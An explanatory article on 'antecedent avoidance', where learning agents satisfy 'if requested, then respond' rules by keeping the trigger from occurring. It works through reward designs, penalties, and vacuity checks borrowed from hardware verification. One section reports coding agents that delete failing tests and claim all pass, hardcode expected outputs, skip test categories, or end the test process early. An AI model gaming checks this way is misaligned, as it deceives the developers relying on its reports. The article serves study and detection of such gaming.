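# When a learning agent satisfies "if requested, then respond" by preventing the request

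## The response formula and the ways to satisfy it

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as the software that steers a robot, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more of them. Rules that stretch over time are awkward to state as rewards, so researchers often write them in temporal logic, a formal language for claims about what happens always, eventually, or until something else happens. They then derive the reward from the rule or check the trained agent against it. One standard rule has the form "if requested, then respond", which means that whenever one event (the trigger) occurs, another event (the response) must eventually follow.

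An agent can comply with such a rule either by responding every time the trigger occurs or by keeping the trigger from ever occurring. The second way is called antecedent avoidance (the antecedent is the "if" part of a conditional). The term applies whether the avoidance is good or bad. A warehouse robot that must deliver whatever it picks up can comply by never picking anything up, but then it is useless. If a robot must wash whenever it enters a chemical spill and complies by never entering one, most people would say that it works well.

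### Runs, "always" and "eventually"

Temporal logic describes runs. A run is one complete history of an agent in its surroundings, divided into steps. It records only which statements from a fixed vocabulary are true at each step, such as "the robot picks up a parcel" or "the robot is in the spill". For example, a short run of the warehouse robot might have a pick-up at step 1, a delivery at step 3, and no true statements at steps 0 and 2.

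Two operators are enough for the rules at issue here:

- G p, read "always p", holds at a step if p is true at that step and at every later one.
- F p, read "eventually p", holds at a step if p is true at that step or at some later one.

Both operators count the present step, so a response that comes in the same step as its trigger is in time.

The meaning of "eventually" depends on whether runs end. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) uses finite runs, because its training episodes stop after a fixed number of steps, so "eventually" means "before the episode ends". *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023) uses endless runs, where "eventually" sets no deadline. An observer who has watched the warehouse robot carry the same parcel for a thousand steps still cannot say that it has broken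 the rule, since it might deliver the parcel at step 1,001. A real robot's logs are finite, so anyone who judges the robot from them should decide in advance how to count a parcel it is still carrying when the log ends.

### What "if" means in the formula

The word "if" enters the formula as the material conditional, which logicians write with an arrow. The conditional "a → b" is false when a is true and b is false, and it is true in every other case. It therefore means the same as "not a, or b". With the trigger in the place of a, and "the response occurs now or later" in the place of b, the cases at any one step are these:

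| Trigger now? | Response now or later? | trigger → F response |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | true |
| no | yes | true |
| yes | no | false |
| yes | yes | true |

In ordinary speech, people expect the two halves of an "if" sentence to be connected, and they consider a promise untested rather than kept if its condition never comes up. The material conditional is either true or false, and it is true whenever the trigger is absent.

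The formula would be useless if the conditional were false at steps without a trigger. The rule has to hold at every step of the run, and at most steps the warehouse robot is not picking anything up. If those steps counted as breaches, the robot could comply only by picking up a parcel at every step. The problem arises when the conditional is true at every step of the run only because the trigger never occurs.

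### The response formula

Put together, the pieces give the response formula:

G(trigger → F response)

The formula G(trigger → F response) means that at every step (G), if the trigger occurs (trigger →), the response occurs then or later (F response). Without the G, only a trigger at the first step would require a response. The formulas for the two robots are G(pick up → F deliver) and G(enter spill → F wash).

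The formula is slightly weaker than the English sentence it stands for. A single response answers every trigger that came before it, so a robot that picks up two parcels and then makes one delivery satisfies G(pick up → F deliver). A designer who wants each parcel delivered needs a separate formula for each parcel's pick-up and delivery. The formula also allows responses without a trigger, so the other robot may wash without ever going near a spill. The catalogue page *Response Property Pattern*, hosted at Kansas State University, contrasts the form on this point with "precedence", which requires a cause before every effect.

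Rules of this form are common. According to the same catalogue page, perhaps the most frequent example is the requirement that a system grant a resource after someone requests it. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) lists "response" as one of a handful of basic task types, next to "never let b happen" and "reach g at some point". Robot engineers call it "delayed reaction". For *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025) collected 116 requirements from the literature on space robots and sorted them by form. The most frequent pattern, with 15 cases, was a delayed reaction that applies only while the machine is in a certain operating mode. With the other variants of delayed reaction, the total is 25.

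One of those 15 concerns an instrument on the Mars rover Perseverance. Whenever the instrument's position drifts beyond a threshold during an experiment, the rover must eventually bring it back. Presumably nobody on the mission would mind if the drift never occurred. But it would be a problem if a computer system never had to grant a resource because it prevented anyone from requesting one.

### Three kinds of run that satisfy it

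A run violates the response formula in only one way: a trigger occurs and no response follows. Runs that satisfy it come in three kinds:

- The trigger occurs, and a response follows every time. The warehouse robot picks up parcels and delivers them.
- The trigger never occurs, because the agent prevented it. Parcels lie on the dock and the robot drives around them.
- The trigger never occurs, for reasons outside the agent. No parcels arrived that day.

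When the trigger never occurs, the formula holds vacuously, meaning that some part of it, here the response, made no difference. Researchers test for this by comparing the formula with altered versions of itself. Whether the agent caused the vacuity is a separate question, and a run often doesn't contain the information needed to answer it. If the vocabulary has words only for picking up and delivering, a day on which the robot ignored forty parcels and a day on which no parcel came produce the same run. Adding "a parcel is on the dock" to the vocabulary would distinguish those two days, but on a day without parcels, it still wouldn't tell apart a robot that would have delivered them and one that would have ignored them.

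An agent has more control over the trigger in some rules than in others. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) catalogues 22 rule patterns drawn from 245 mission requirements in the robotics literature. In its definition of delayed reaction, the response must be a place the robot goes to or an action it performs. The trigger can be either of those, or a condition of the environment that the robot may not control, such as an obstacle in the way.

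The robot controls whether it picks up a parcel or enters a spill, which is why avoidance is so easy in the two examples. But both events also depend on the surroundings, since someone must have sent a parcel and there must be a spill on the floor.

The catalogue illustrates delayed reaction with two runs. When a condition c occurs, the robot must eventually reach location 1. In the satisfying run, c occurs while the robot is in location 2, and the robot moves to location 1. In the violating run, c occurs in the same place, but the robot goes to location 3 and stays there forever. A run in which c never occurs would also satisfy the formula, but a designer can easily overlook this case when c occurs in every example.

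### The formula as a machine with two states

A computer that trains or monitors an agent needs to evaluate the formula step by step, while the run unfolds. It can do so with an automaton, a simple device that is always in one of a few states and moves between them according to what happens. For the response formula two states are enough, "nothing owed" and "response owed". The automaton starts in "nothing owed" and moves as follows:

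| Current state | What happens in this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| nothing owed | no trigger, or trigger and response together | nothing owed |
| nothing owed | trigger without response | response owed |
| response owed | no response | response owed |
| response owed | response | nothing owed |

A finite run satisfies the formula if the automaton is in "nothing owed" after the last step. An endless run has no last step, so it satisfies the formula if the automaton is in an accepting state, here "nothing owed", infinitely often, which is the condition Shao and Kwiatkowska describe for Büchi automata. A run with an unanswered trigger fails because, from some point on, the automaton stays in "response owed".

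The automaton's state shows whether a request is still unanswered, but not whether one was ever made. The automaton ends in its initial state if a robot stands in a corner, and also if the robot picks up and delivers a thousand parcels one after the other, moving the automaton back and forth a thousand times.

### Policies and the satisfaction probability

Training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives the agent an action, or probabilities for several actions, in each situation. For the warehouse robot to act differently when a requested delivery is still due, its policy must have access to that fact. A common way to provide it is to pair the state of the environment with the state of the automaton and let the policy depend on both.

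The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each transition. Temporal logic also requires labels that record which statements of the vocabulary are true in each state. Bacchiani stresses that a formula can refer to the environment only through these labels. Because transitions are random, one policy can produce many different runs, and the parcel may slip in only some of them.

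The satisfaction probability of a policy is the probability that a run it produces satisfies the formula. Littman and colleagues describe the agent's aim as making this probability as high as it can be, and it is also the figure that researchers usually report for a trained agent. For the response formula it is a sum of two parts:

satisfaction probability = Pr(the trigger never occurs) + Pr(the trigger occurs and every trigger gets its response)

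The sum doesn't show how large each part is. Suppose one warehouse robot picks up a parcel on each of 100 runs and delivers 95 of them, while another picks up a parcel on only 10 of its 100 runs and delivers 5. The second robot also satisfies the formula on 95 runs, because the formula holds on the 90 runs without a pickup. Both robots have an estimated satisfaction probability of 0.95, although the first fails to deliver 5% of the parcels it picks up and the second fails to deliver half.

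Bacchiani gives a case in which even the ordinary measure of task success does not distinguish responding to a request from avoiding it. In FrozenLake, a small grid world often used as a test problem, an agent must cross a frozen surface to a goal without stepping into a hole. Bacchiani adds a response formula under which an agent that passes a square marked "act" must later pass one marked "reset". Two routes reach the goal in eight moves without touching a hole. One goes through "act" and then "reset", while the other never passes through "act". Both earn the same reward and satisfy the whole specification with probability 1. Requiring the agent to complete the task therefore does not ensure that the trigger occurs.

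### Same formula, different verdicts

In FrozenLake the labels "act" and "reset" have no particular meaning, so there is little reason to prefer one way of satisfying the formula to the other. With the warehouse robot and the spill robot, most readers will have a preference. Yet replacing "pick up" with "enter spill" and "deliver" with "wash" turns the first robot's formula into the second's. The automaton is the same, and a policy that never lets the trigger happen satisfies either formula with probability 1. If never picking up a parcel is gaming, meaning that it satisfies the formula but defeats the designer's purpose, and never entering a spill is sensible, then the difference must come from something other than the formula.

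The judgment about whether avoiding a trigger is gaming comes at least partly from common knowledge about warehouses and chemicals. That knowledge has exceptions. A robot that leaves a leaking parcel on the dock may be doing what its owner would want, and a robot whose job is to pull injured workers out of spills should not stay clear of them. For less familiar triggers, an outsider may have no intuition at all. What, then, must someone who has a trained agent, a response formula and a high satisfaction probability find out about the agent and the designer before calling the avoidance of a trigger gaming?

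## Why training can favour never triggering the duty

For a simple task, we can work out on paper whether the reward used to train the agent favours responding to the trigger or avoiding it.

Suppose the warehouse robot delivers 95% of the parcels it picks up, and drops and permanently loses the other 5%. It could instead leave every parcel on the dock, which never goes wrong. Which option earns more depends on how the designer turns the response formula into a reward.

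### A reward for satisfying the formula

The most direct reward is 1 for a run that satisfies the formula and 0 for a run that violates it. The robot's average reward is then the probability that a run satisfies the formula, which falls as the robot picks up more parcels. It is 1 if the robot never picks anything up, 0.95 if it picks up one parcel per run, and 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60, if it picks up ten and all ten must arrive.

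The figure for ten parcels assumes that slips are independent and that each parcel has its own formula. If a single formula covers all parcels, one delivery answers every earlier pick-up. Only the last parcel then matters, so the robot scores 0.95 however many it picks up, which is still less than 1.

Greater skill brings a robot's score closer to an idle robot's but can't raise it any higher. A robot that delivers 99.9% of its parcels scores about 0.99 on ten of them. Only a perfect robot matches an idle one, and then the reward doesn't favour either.

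The gap is widest at the start of training, when the robot has not yet learned to deliver. If only one delivery in five succeeds, picking up a parcel scores 0.2, compared with 1 for leaving it. A robot that responds to this difference stops picking up parcels and so gets little practice at delivering them. Training algorithms usually force the robot to try some random actions, so it may still improve. But even with practice, picking up a parcel would score at most 0.95, which is less than the robot already gets for leaving it.

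### A reward at every step

A single reward at the end of a run gives the agent little to learn from, and if the run never ends, the agent never receives it. Many methods therefore give rewards during the run, for instance 1 for every step that the automaton spends in its accepting state, "nothing owed". They keep the total finite by discounting future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps from now by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1.

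With γ = 0.99, a robot that never picks anything up collects

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

A robot that picks up a parcel at the first step and is certain to deliver it ten steps later receives no reward during those ten steps, because the automaton is in "response owed". It loses the first ten terms of the sum, about 9.6, and ends up with about 90.4. It satisfies the formula with probability 1, just as the idle robot does, but receives less reward.

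The loss also depends on when the errand happens. If the robot starts the same errand a hundred steps later, it loses only about 3.5. This reward therefore gives an agent a reason to delay its duties, even when it plans to carry them out.

Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, show that ordinary discounting can favour a policy with a lower probability of satisfying the formula. In their example, an agent can choose option A, which is certain to reach an accepting state at every second step forever, or option B. With probability α, option B reaches an accepting state at every step forever; otherwise, the agent gets stuck in a state where it can never satisfy the formula. The discounted value is 1/(1 − γ²) for A and α/(1 − γ) for B. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6, these values are about 50 and 60. The agent therefore chooses B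 and satisfies the formula 60% of the time, although A would satisfy it every time.

In terms of requests and responses, A could be a machine that answers every request but has one outstanding half of the time. B could be a machine that tries to stop requests from arriving, but in 40% of cases ends up with one it can never answer. B scores higher under ordinary discounting, because time spent on a duty counts as time lost.

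To remedy this, Voloshin and colleagues propose "eventual discounting", which applies the discount only at accepting steps. The weight of step i is γ raised to the number of earlier steps at which the automaton was in an accepting state. With γ = 0.99, the first accepting step earns 1, the second 0.99 and the third 0.99², no matter how much time passes between them. The ten steps that the robot spends on its delivery still earn nothing, but they no longer reduce later rewards. The robot therefore collects 100, the same as the robot that never picks anything up.

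The new discounting removes the penalty for being busy, so the robot that picks up the parcel ties with the idle robot, but only if delivery is certain. If the parcel slips with probability 0.05 and the automaton then stays in "response owed" forever, the robot that picks it up earns 95 on average, and the idle robot again earns more.

The method is meant to find a policy with the highest possible satisfaction probability, so this isn't a flaw in it. Voloshin and colleagues prove that the satisfaction probability of the policy it finds is at most 2 log(1/γ) times O below the best possible. Here O is the average number of accepting steps on runs that violate the formula, for the policy where that average is highest.

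A variant of the robot shows why those steps matter. This robot runs errands forever, spends one step in "nothing owed" before each of them, and can't make up for a lost parcel with a later delivery. It eventually loses one, so its satisfaction probability is 0. Until then it collects 20 accepting steps on average, and with γ = 0.99 it earns about 17 of a possible 100. With γ = 0.999 it earns about 20 of a possible 1,000, a share much closer to its satisfaction probability. As the reward tracks the satisfaction probability more closely, it also reproduces the ranking from the previous section more exactly, with the idle robot on top.

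### Pay for deliveries and a penalty for losses

A designer who wants parcels to arrive can reward deliveries directly. Suppose the robot gets 1 for each parcel it delivers and loses c for each parcel it picks up and fails to deliver. Picking up a parcel is then worth 0.95 − 0.05c on average, while leaving it on the dock is worth 0.

| Penalty c | Average value of a pick-up | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
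| 1 | 0.90 | pick up |
| 10 | 0.45 | pick up |
| 19 | 0 | tie |
| 30 | −0.55 | leave it |

Picking up a parcel is worthwhile for the agent only while the penalty c is below 19. If a designer raises the penalty from 10 to 30 to reduce lost parcels, losses will fall to zero because deliveries will too. Anyone who monitors only losses would mistake this for success.

For a robot that delivers with probability p, the limit is p/(1 − p). It is 99 for a robot that delivers 99% of its parcels, 4 for one that delivers 80%, and 1 for one that delivers half. A penalty of 10 is therefore below the limit for the fully trained robot but above it for the same robot early in training. Someone who tests different penalties only on a robot that already works could miss this.

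Harsher penalties can work as intended. Suppose the robot can also drive slowly, which raises its success rate to 99% but reduces its reward by 0.2 per parcel for lost time. A slow delivery is worth 0.79 − 0.01c. It beats a fast delivery once c exceeds 4, and it beats doing nothing until c reaches 79. Between those values, the robot delivers slowly, as the designer hoped. Above 79, it has no more careful option and can avoid losses only by avoiding parcels.

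### Payment when no duty is in force

Rewarding the agent at every step has a further effect when it also has a task of its own. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to add rules to such an agent. The agent keeps the rewards of its original task. A separate component, the bolt, named after a Star Wars device that keeps droids obedient, monitors the run and gives an extra reward whenever the run so far satisfies a given formula. The bolt also gives the agent the state of the automaton. In one of the paper's examples, a robot waiter must serve every guest one drink and one snack without serving alcohol to minors, but only the bolt has information about ages.

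Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, prove that the automaton for a conditional rule is in an accepting state at every step as long as the trigger stays absent. The bolt therefore rewards the agent as much when there is nothing to obey as when it obeys the rule. In their experiments, agents prolonged their runs to collect more of this reward and got stuck in cycles. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an article on the same line of research, gives the example of a car that must stop when pedestrians are at a crossing. The car earns the extra reward whenever no pedestrians are around, so it can gain by staying on the road instead of reaching its destination.

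Neufeld and colleagues work through a small case in a game where a merchant gathers resources and sells them. The merchant earns 50 points for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it unloads at the market. A rule forbids extracting wood when the merchant is at a tree, and the bolt pays r points per step for compliance. The discount factor is 0.9. The merchant starts in an area where bandits attack it, and the calculation compares three policies:

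- It obeys the rule, takes only ore, and sells it at the market.
- It ignores the rule and sells both ore and wood.
- It stays where it is and keeps trying to escape from the bandits, which never works. After 15 attempts it incurs a penalty of 50 points.

The third policy never brings the merchant to a tree, so the rule never applies, and the bolt gives reward for 15 steps instead of 10. Obedience beats ignoring the rule only if r is greater than 103.1, and beats staying with the bandits only if r is less than 60.0, so no value of r makes it beat both.

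This impossibility depends on the assumption that the merchant loses only a single step of the bolt's reward when it takes wood. A formula that begins with "always" can't become true again after a violation, so a bolt that follows De Giacomo and colleagues exactly would stop giving the reward for the rest of the run. With that change, the lower limit on r drops from 103.1 to about 22, and any r between 22 and 60 makes the merchant obey. The incentive to stall remains, since any r above 60 keeps the merchant with the bandits, but a careful designer could get around it in this example.

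De Giacomo and colleagues also describe a version of the reward that is given only when an episode ends. This removes the reason to prolong a run, but it also restores the first reward in this section, under which an idle robot scores 1 and a working one scores 0.95.

### Penalties for violations

The alternative in the 2024 paper is the normative restraining bolt, which gives no reward for compliance and deducts points for each violation. It follows an old idea from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, that calling something obligatory means that omitting it brings a sanction. The designer writes a formula for the violation, for example "at some point the merchant is at a tree and extracts", and attaches a negative reward to it.

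This solves the problem in the merchant's case. Without the payments for compliance, obeying the rule is worth about 75 points and staying with the bandits about −10. Taking the wood is worth 143 points minus about two thirds of the penalty. Any penalty above 103.1 therefore makes obedience the best of the three policies, and raising it further doesn't make stalling more attractive.

When a rule allows a delayed response, an unanswered trigger might still get its response as long as the run continues, so there is no moment at which to impose the penalty. Neufeld and colleagues therefore give such duties a deadline and impose the penalty if the deadline arrives before the response. For the warehouse robot, the deadline could be the end of the shift.

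The penalties still leave the agent the option of never triggering the duty. A warehouse robot that leaves all parcels on the dock now gets 0 from the rule rather than a steady reward. But each pick-up brings an average penalty of 0.05c, so 0 is still the highest reward the rule offers. The robot works only if its original task's reward for deliveries outweighs the penalty. Similarly, the merchant goes to market because selling ore earns points.

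The 2024 case studies place the merchant on a larger map under three sets of rules, with 5,000 training episodes for each:

- Under the "pacifist" rules, the merchant must stay out of dangerous areas (penalty 5), and if bandits attack it in one anyway, it must give up its goods instead of fighting (penalty 120). The map forces it through one dangerous area, where it gives up its goods. It then goes around a second one, although the route through it has more resources.
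- Under the "environmentally friendly" rules, the merchant may not extract wood unless it has none. It extracts wood exactly once.
- Under the "early" rule, the merchant must get from home to the market before sunset. It takes a shorter and less profitable route and arrives in time.

The duty to give up the goods is a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning a duty that arises only once something undesirable has happened. The merchant keeps that duty from arising by going around the second dangerous area, as the designers want, since they also wrote a rule against entering such areas. But this result depends on the automaton returning to its initial state after each violation, so that a second violation brings an additional penalty. Without this reset, according to the paper, the merchant would have had no reason to stay out of the second area.

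### Penalties in a larger game

These maps are small enough for the agent to store a value for every situation and action in a table. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, apply the same penalties to agents that use neural networks, trained with two standard algorithms called DQN and PPO. The test is a version of Pac-Man, in which the agent eats food pellets in a maze and can earn 200 extra points for eating a ghost while the ghost is "scared". One rule forbids eating ghosts:

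| Agent | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no rule | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
| DQN, with rule | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| PPO, no rule | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
| PPO, with rule | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |

The agents gave up most of the points from ghosts and won slightly more often than before. Violations and scores both fell as the penalty rose, until both levelled off. The agents kept playing despite the penalty because they could obey the rule almost perfectly and still earn plenty of points from pellets and from winning. A similar penalty could make a robot idle if it can't do its job without risking a violation.

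Another set of rules is closer to the response formula. It requires the agent to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100, still discourages eating ghosts, and adds that the agent must stand still for a turn after eating one. The first rule therefore pushes the agent to trigger the duty to stand still. The DQN agent ate 0.86 ghosts per game on average and never failed to stop afterwards. The PPO agent ate 1.10 and failed to stop about three times in a thousand games. Since both agents ate ghosts, neither complied merely by avoiding the trigger.

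An agent can also avoid missing a deadline by preventing it from arriving. The rule about eating a ghost before reaching 100 points is violated only if the score reaches 100. When Neufeld and colleagues combined this rule with the ban on eating ghosts and left out the duty to stand still, the DQN agent violated it in 41% of games and ate only 0.09 ghosts per game. So in about half of the games it neither ate a ghost nor reached 100 points. It may have stalled, or a ghost may have caught it early. The averages are consistent with both.

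Choosing the size of the penalties is another problem. In 2024, the researchers found them by trial and error. AIhub describes a 2025 version that ranks the rules strictly and calculates penalties large enough to enforce the ranking. In the 2026 paper, Neufeld and colleagues warn against strict rankings with the example of a self-driving car whose highest priority is to avoid collisions. Any trip carries some risk of a collision, so if staying in the garage carries none, the best policy is to stay parked. The robot with the penalty of 30 had the same problem, but here no reward for driving is large enough to change the best policy. The researchers instead look for penalties that let a large improvement on a lower-ranked rule make up for a slight deterioration on a higher-ranked one.

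### Coding agents that remove the tests

Outside of games, the clearest reports of agents removing the thing a check applied to come from software development. A coding agent is a language model that edits and runs code on its own, and its success is usually measured by a suite of automated tests. It works under roughly the rule "whenever a test runs, it must pass", where the trigger is the test running and the response is the test passing. An agent can comply by writing correct code or by preventing the tests it would fail from running.

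In *AI Deleted My Tests and Said 'All Tests Pass'*, the programmer Jeongho Nam describes a single project in which agents both deleted tests and excluded them from checks. He asked agents to translate a software library from one programming language to another, file by file, until about 80,000 lines of tests passed. The first agent left out two thirds of the library's core logic and deleted every failing test, which made the test directory 70% smaller. It then reported that all tests passed. Nam told the second agent not to modify, delete or simplify tests. It left them alone but copied the expected outputs for all 168 test structures into the code. The third agent rebuilt the library on top of a different one that couldn't do everything the tests required, then configured the automatic checks to skip five categories of tests.

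The third agent's exclusions fit the pattern of antecedent avoidance well. Tests from the five categories never run in the check that decides whether the project passes, so they can't fail. The first agent's deletions fit the pattern only if one looks at that final check alone. Earlier in the session, the tests had already run and failed, so the trigger had occurred without the required response, and the agent then deleted the evidence. The second agent didn't avoid the trigger, since the tests ran and it produced fake responses to them.

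The final check wasn't entirely vacuous in any of these runs, since many tests remained and passed. Nam's account is also only one developer's report of three failed runs, and he doesn't name the models. A fourth attempt succeeded after he switched models and translated one file by hand as an example, but he says he can't tell which change made the difference.

Figures for larger numbers of runs don't separate deletion from other tampering. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reviews attempts by one of the team's own models to solve programming tasks from its training data. The model tampered with the tests in 3.69% of the attempts and with the software that runs them in 8.25%. The first category includes skipped tests, weakened tests and changes to the expected results. In the last two cases the test still runs, so the trigger occurs. The share of attempts that removed tests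 must therefore be smaller than the combined figures suggest.

The model was also less successful on tasks where it tampered. It solved 60% of tasks overall, but only 47% of those where it tampered with tests and 41% of those where it tampered with the test software. A model may tamper mainly when it is stuck, so these figures don't show that tampering causes failure. But they give no sign that tampering helped in these tasks, where the team had already closed some known loopholes.

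Whether removing a test increases the agent's reward depends largely on which copy of the tests is used for grading. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding agent and listed ways it might cheat. Their grading software discards the agent's changes to the graded test files and runs its own hidden version. Deleting one of those tests doesn't raise the agent's reward, so the reward can't reinforce the deletion. Some of the tests that check whether existing features still work lack this protection, so the agent's changes to them can remain in place during grading. The list has separate entries for marking an existing test as "skip" and for changing which tests the software selects, both of which can prevent a test from running. It distinguishes these from weakening a test and from writing a new test that cannot fail. One such new test checked whether every number was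 at most 1 or at least 0, which is true of all numbers.

Researchers can also hold some tests back. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of cheating, the agent can edit every file in its working directory, including the test script and the list of test cases. The designers set aside a random 30% of the cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agent. An agent that deleted the visible cases it failed would pass the visible check but could still fail the hidden cases.

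The case closest to the strict form leaves the test files untouched. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a solution whose first action is to end the whole test process and report success to the operating system, before any actual result is compared with an expected one. Every comparison that ran came out right, but only because none ran, just as the idle robot delivers every parcel it picks up. The same paper describes another trick, in which the comparisons run but come out as correct whatever the real answer is. In that case the trigger occurs every time but the response is fake, so counting the comparisons that ran would expose only the first trick.

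## Checking whether the trigger ever occurred

A reviewer given a trained agent, a response formula and a high satisfaction probability should first check whether the trigger occurred in the runs behind that probability. Engineers who verify computer chips faced the same problem in the 1990s, and their method works for learning agents with few changes.

### Antecedent failure in hardware

Chip designers use model checking, in which a program determines whether a model of a circuit satisfies a temporal-logic formula. The program produces a counterexample if the formula fails, but if it holds, the engineer may learn nothing more.

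Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, explain how a satisfied rule can mislead, using the rule that an acknowledgment must follow every request. The requests come from the circuit's surroundings, which the engineer also has to model. If the modeled surroundings never produce a request, the rule holds for any circuit, including one that can't acknowledge anything. Gurfinkel and Chechik trace the name "antecedent failure" for this problem to Beatty and Bryant (1994), in *Formally Verifying a Microprocessor Using a Simulation Methodology*.

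Beer and colleagues, at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, reported that typically 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design. They also gave a more general definition, under which a formula holds vacuously if one of its parts can be replaced with any other formula without changing the result. In antecedent failure, that part is the response, but it can also be the trigger. For example, if the spill robot washes at the last step of every run, G(enter spill → F wash) holds whatever replaces "enter spill".

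If a part appears only once in the formula, it is enough to test the replacement that makes the formula hardest to satisfy, instead of trying every possible replacement, which would be impossible. For the response, that replacement is "false", a statement that is never true. If the formula still holds with this replacement, it would hold with any other response too.

Engineers can also ask for a witness, which is a run that satisfies the formula and contains a request. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2004) recommend running vacuity detection with every use of a model checker. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper about the software that runs AI agents, reports that commercial model checkers now include vacuity detection as a standard step, but that nothing equivalent exists for the hand-written commands and test suites that people use to check an agent's work.

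### Replacing the response by "false"

For the response formula, the replacement takes three lines:

1. G(trigger → F false) is the response formula with "false" as the response.
2. G(trigger → false) means the same, because something that is never true can't eventually be true either.
3. G(not trigger) also means the same, because a conditional whose second half is false holds only when its first half is false.

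The altered formula therefore means "the trigger never occurs". A reviewer can evaluate it on existing runs without retraining the agent. If a run satisfies both formulas, the original holds vacuously. A run that satisfies the original but violates the altered formula is a witness, because the trigger occurred and the agent responded.

With a single response formula, the reviewer could search the logs for the trigger. Replacing the response with "false" is more useful when the formula is part of a longer specification. In Bacchiani's FrozenLake example, replacing "reset" with "false" gives a specification that requires the agent to reach the goal, avoid the holes and never visit "act". The route through "act" and "reset" fails this altered specification, so that route needed the "reset" square, while the other route passes.

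Checking whether the automaton ever entered "response owed" misses any trigger whose response comes in the same step, because the automaton then stays in "nothing owed" even though the response was needed.

The replacement can also go wrong when the trigger and the response share a word. Take the rule that a robot holding a parcel must eventually stop holding it, G(hold → F not hold). Replacing "hold" with "false" in both places makes the rule true of every run, and replacing it with "true" makes the rule false of every run. Neither result helps, so the reviewer should replace only the response, "not hold". Gurfinkel and Chechik discuss definitions of vacuity for cases where several occurrences of a word have to change together, and describe how adding an irrelevant word to the model's vocabulary can change the verdict under the older definition.

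The same idea works for test suites. The response there is "the test passes", so replacing it with "false" means changing the expected results so that every test should fail. The reviewer then reruns the check on the agent's finished code. If the check still reports success, its outcome did not depend on the test results. This would expose both a program that ends the test process early and one that makes every comparison come out as correct. It is best to change one group of tests at a time, because otherwise failures in the tests that still run would hide the fact that others no longer do.

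### Rules with time limits

A model checker needs a model that it can search completely. Engineers rarely have one for a car or a robot, so they simulate the machine many times and check the recordings. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) adapted the test for antecedent failure to such recordings and to rules with time limits.

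One example is the rule that if a request occurs in the first 5 seconds, an acknowledgment must follow within 10 seconds. The altered formula is "no request occurs in the first 5 seconds". A request at second 7 doesn't count, because the rule only covers requests in the first 5 seconds. When one rule contains another, their time windows add. If the outer rule applies from second 1 to second 2, and the inner rule applies 4 to 6 seconds later, the inner trigger counts from second 5 to second 8.

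Dokhanchi and colleagues tried the test on a simulated automatic transmission. They used S-TaLiRo, a tool that searches for inputs under which a simulated system breaks a rule, and then counted the runs in which each rule's condition never held:

| Rule | Condition | Runs without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| After a shift from second gear to first, no return to second for 2.5 seconds | a shift from second to first | 1,989 of 2,000 |
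| After a shift into first gear, stay there for 2.5 seconds | a shift into first | 1,994 of 2,000 |
| If the engine never exceeds 4,500 rpm, the car's speed stays at or below 85 for the first 10 seconds | the engine never exceeds 4,500 rpm | 97 of 307 |
| Once the car's speed reaches 80 in the first 10 seconds, the engine stays at or below 4,500 rpm | a speed of 80 in the first 10 seconds | 1,996 of 2,000 |

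Only 11 of the 2,000 runs tested the first rule. Someone who knew just that no violation occurred in 2,000 simulations would greatly overestimate the evidence for the transmission.

The last rule's formula also doesn't match its requirement in words, which was that the car's speed exceeds 80 within 10 seconds *and* the engine stays below 4,500 rpm from then on. The formula requires only that at some moment in the first 10 seconds, *if* the speed is at least 80, the engine stays at or below 4,500 rpm. Any moment when the car is slower than 80 satisfies this, so a car that starts from a standstill can't violate the formula, and even the 4 runs that reached 80 would not have tested it.

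The count of 1,996 did not reveal this because it covered only runs in which the car never reached 80. Replacing the response with "false" in the formula as written gives "at some moment in the first 10 seconds, the speed is below 80", which every run from a standstill satisfies. Searching for the trigger is a reliable shortcut for rules that begin with "always", as the response formula does. For other rules, the reviewer should do the full replacement.

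Such mistakes are common. In a study that Dokhanchi and colleagues drew on, 30 people used a graphical tool to turn plain-English requirements for a car into formulas. Of the 87 formulas that the researchers checked by computer, 5 were impossible to satisfy or impossible to violate, another 9 contained a redundant requirement, and 5 more had a part that could never affect the result. So before evaluating any runs, it is worth checking that the formula can be violated.

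### The vacuity score

A learned policy produces many runs, and the trigger may occur in only some of them. Bacchiani summarises them with a vacuity score, which is the share of runs without any need for the response, among those that satisfy the formula:

vacuity score = 1 − Pr(the response was needed, given that the run satisfies the formula)

The response was needed if the run would violate the formula with the response replaced by "false". For "if requested, then respond", this means a request occurred.

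Suppose a reviewer records 1,000 runs of a warehouse robot:

| What happened | Runs | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| The robot picked nothing up | 931 | satisfied |
| It delivered after every pick-up | 49 | satisfied |
| It left a pick-up without a delivery | 20 | violated |

The robot satisfies the formula on 980 runs, so its estimated satisfaction probability is 0.98. It needed to deliver in 49 of those 980 runs, so its vacuity score is 1 − 49/980 = 0.95.

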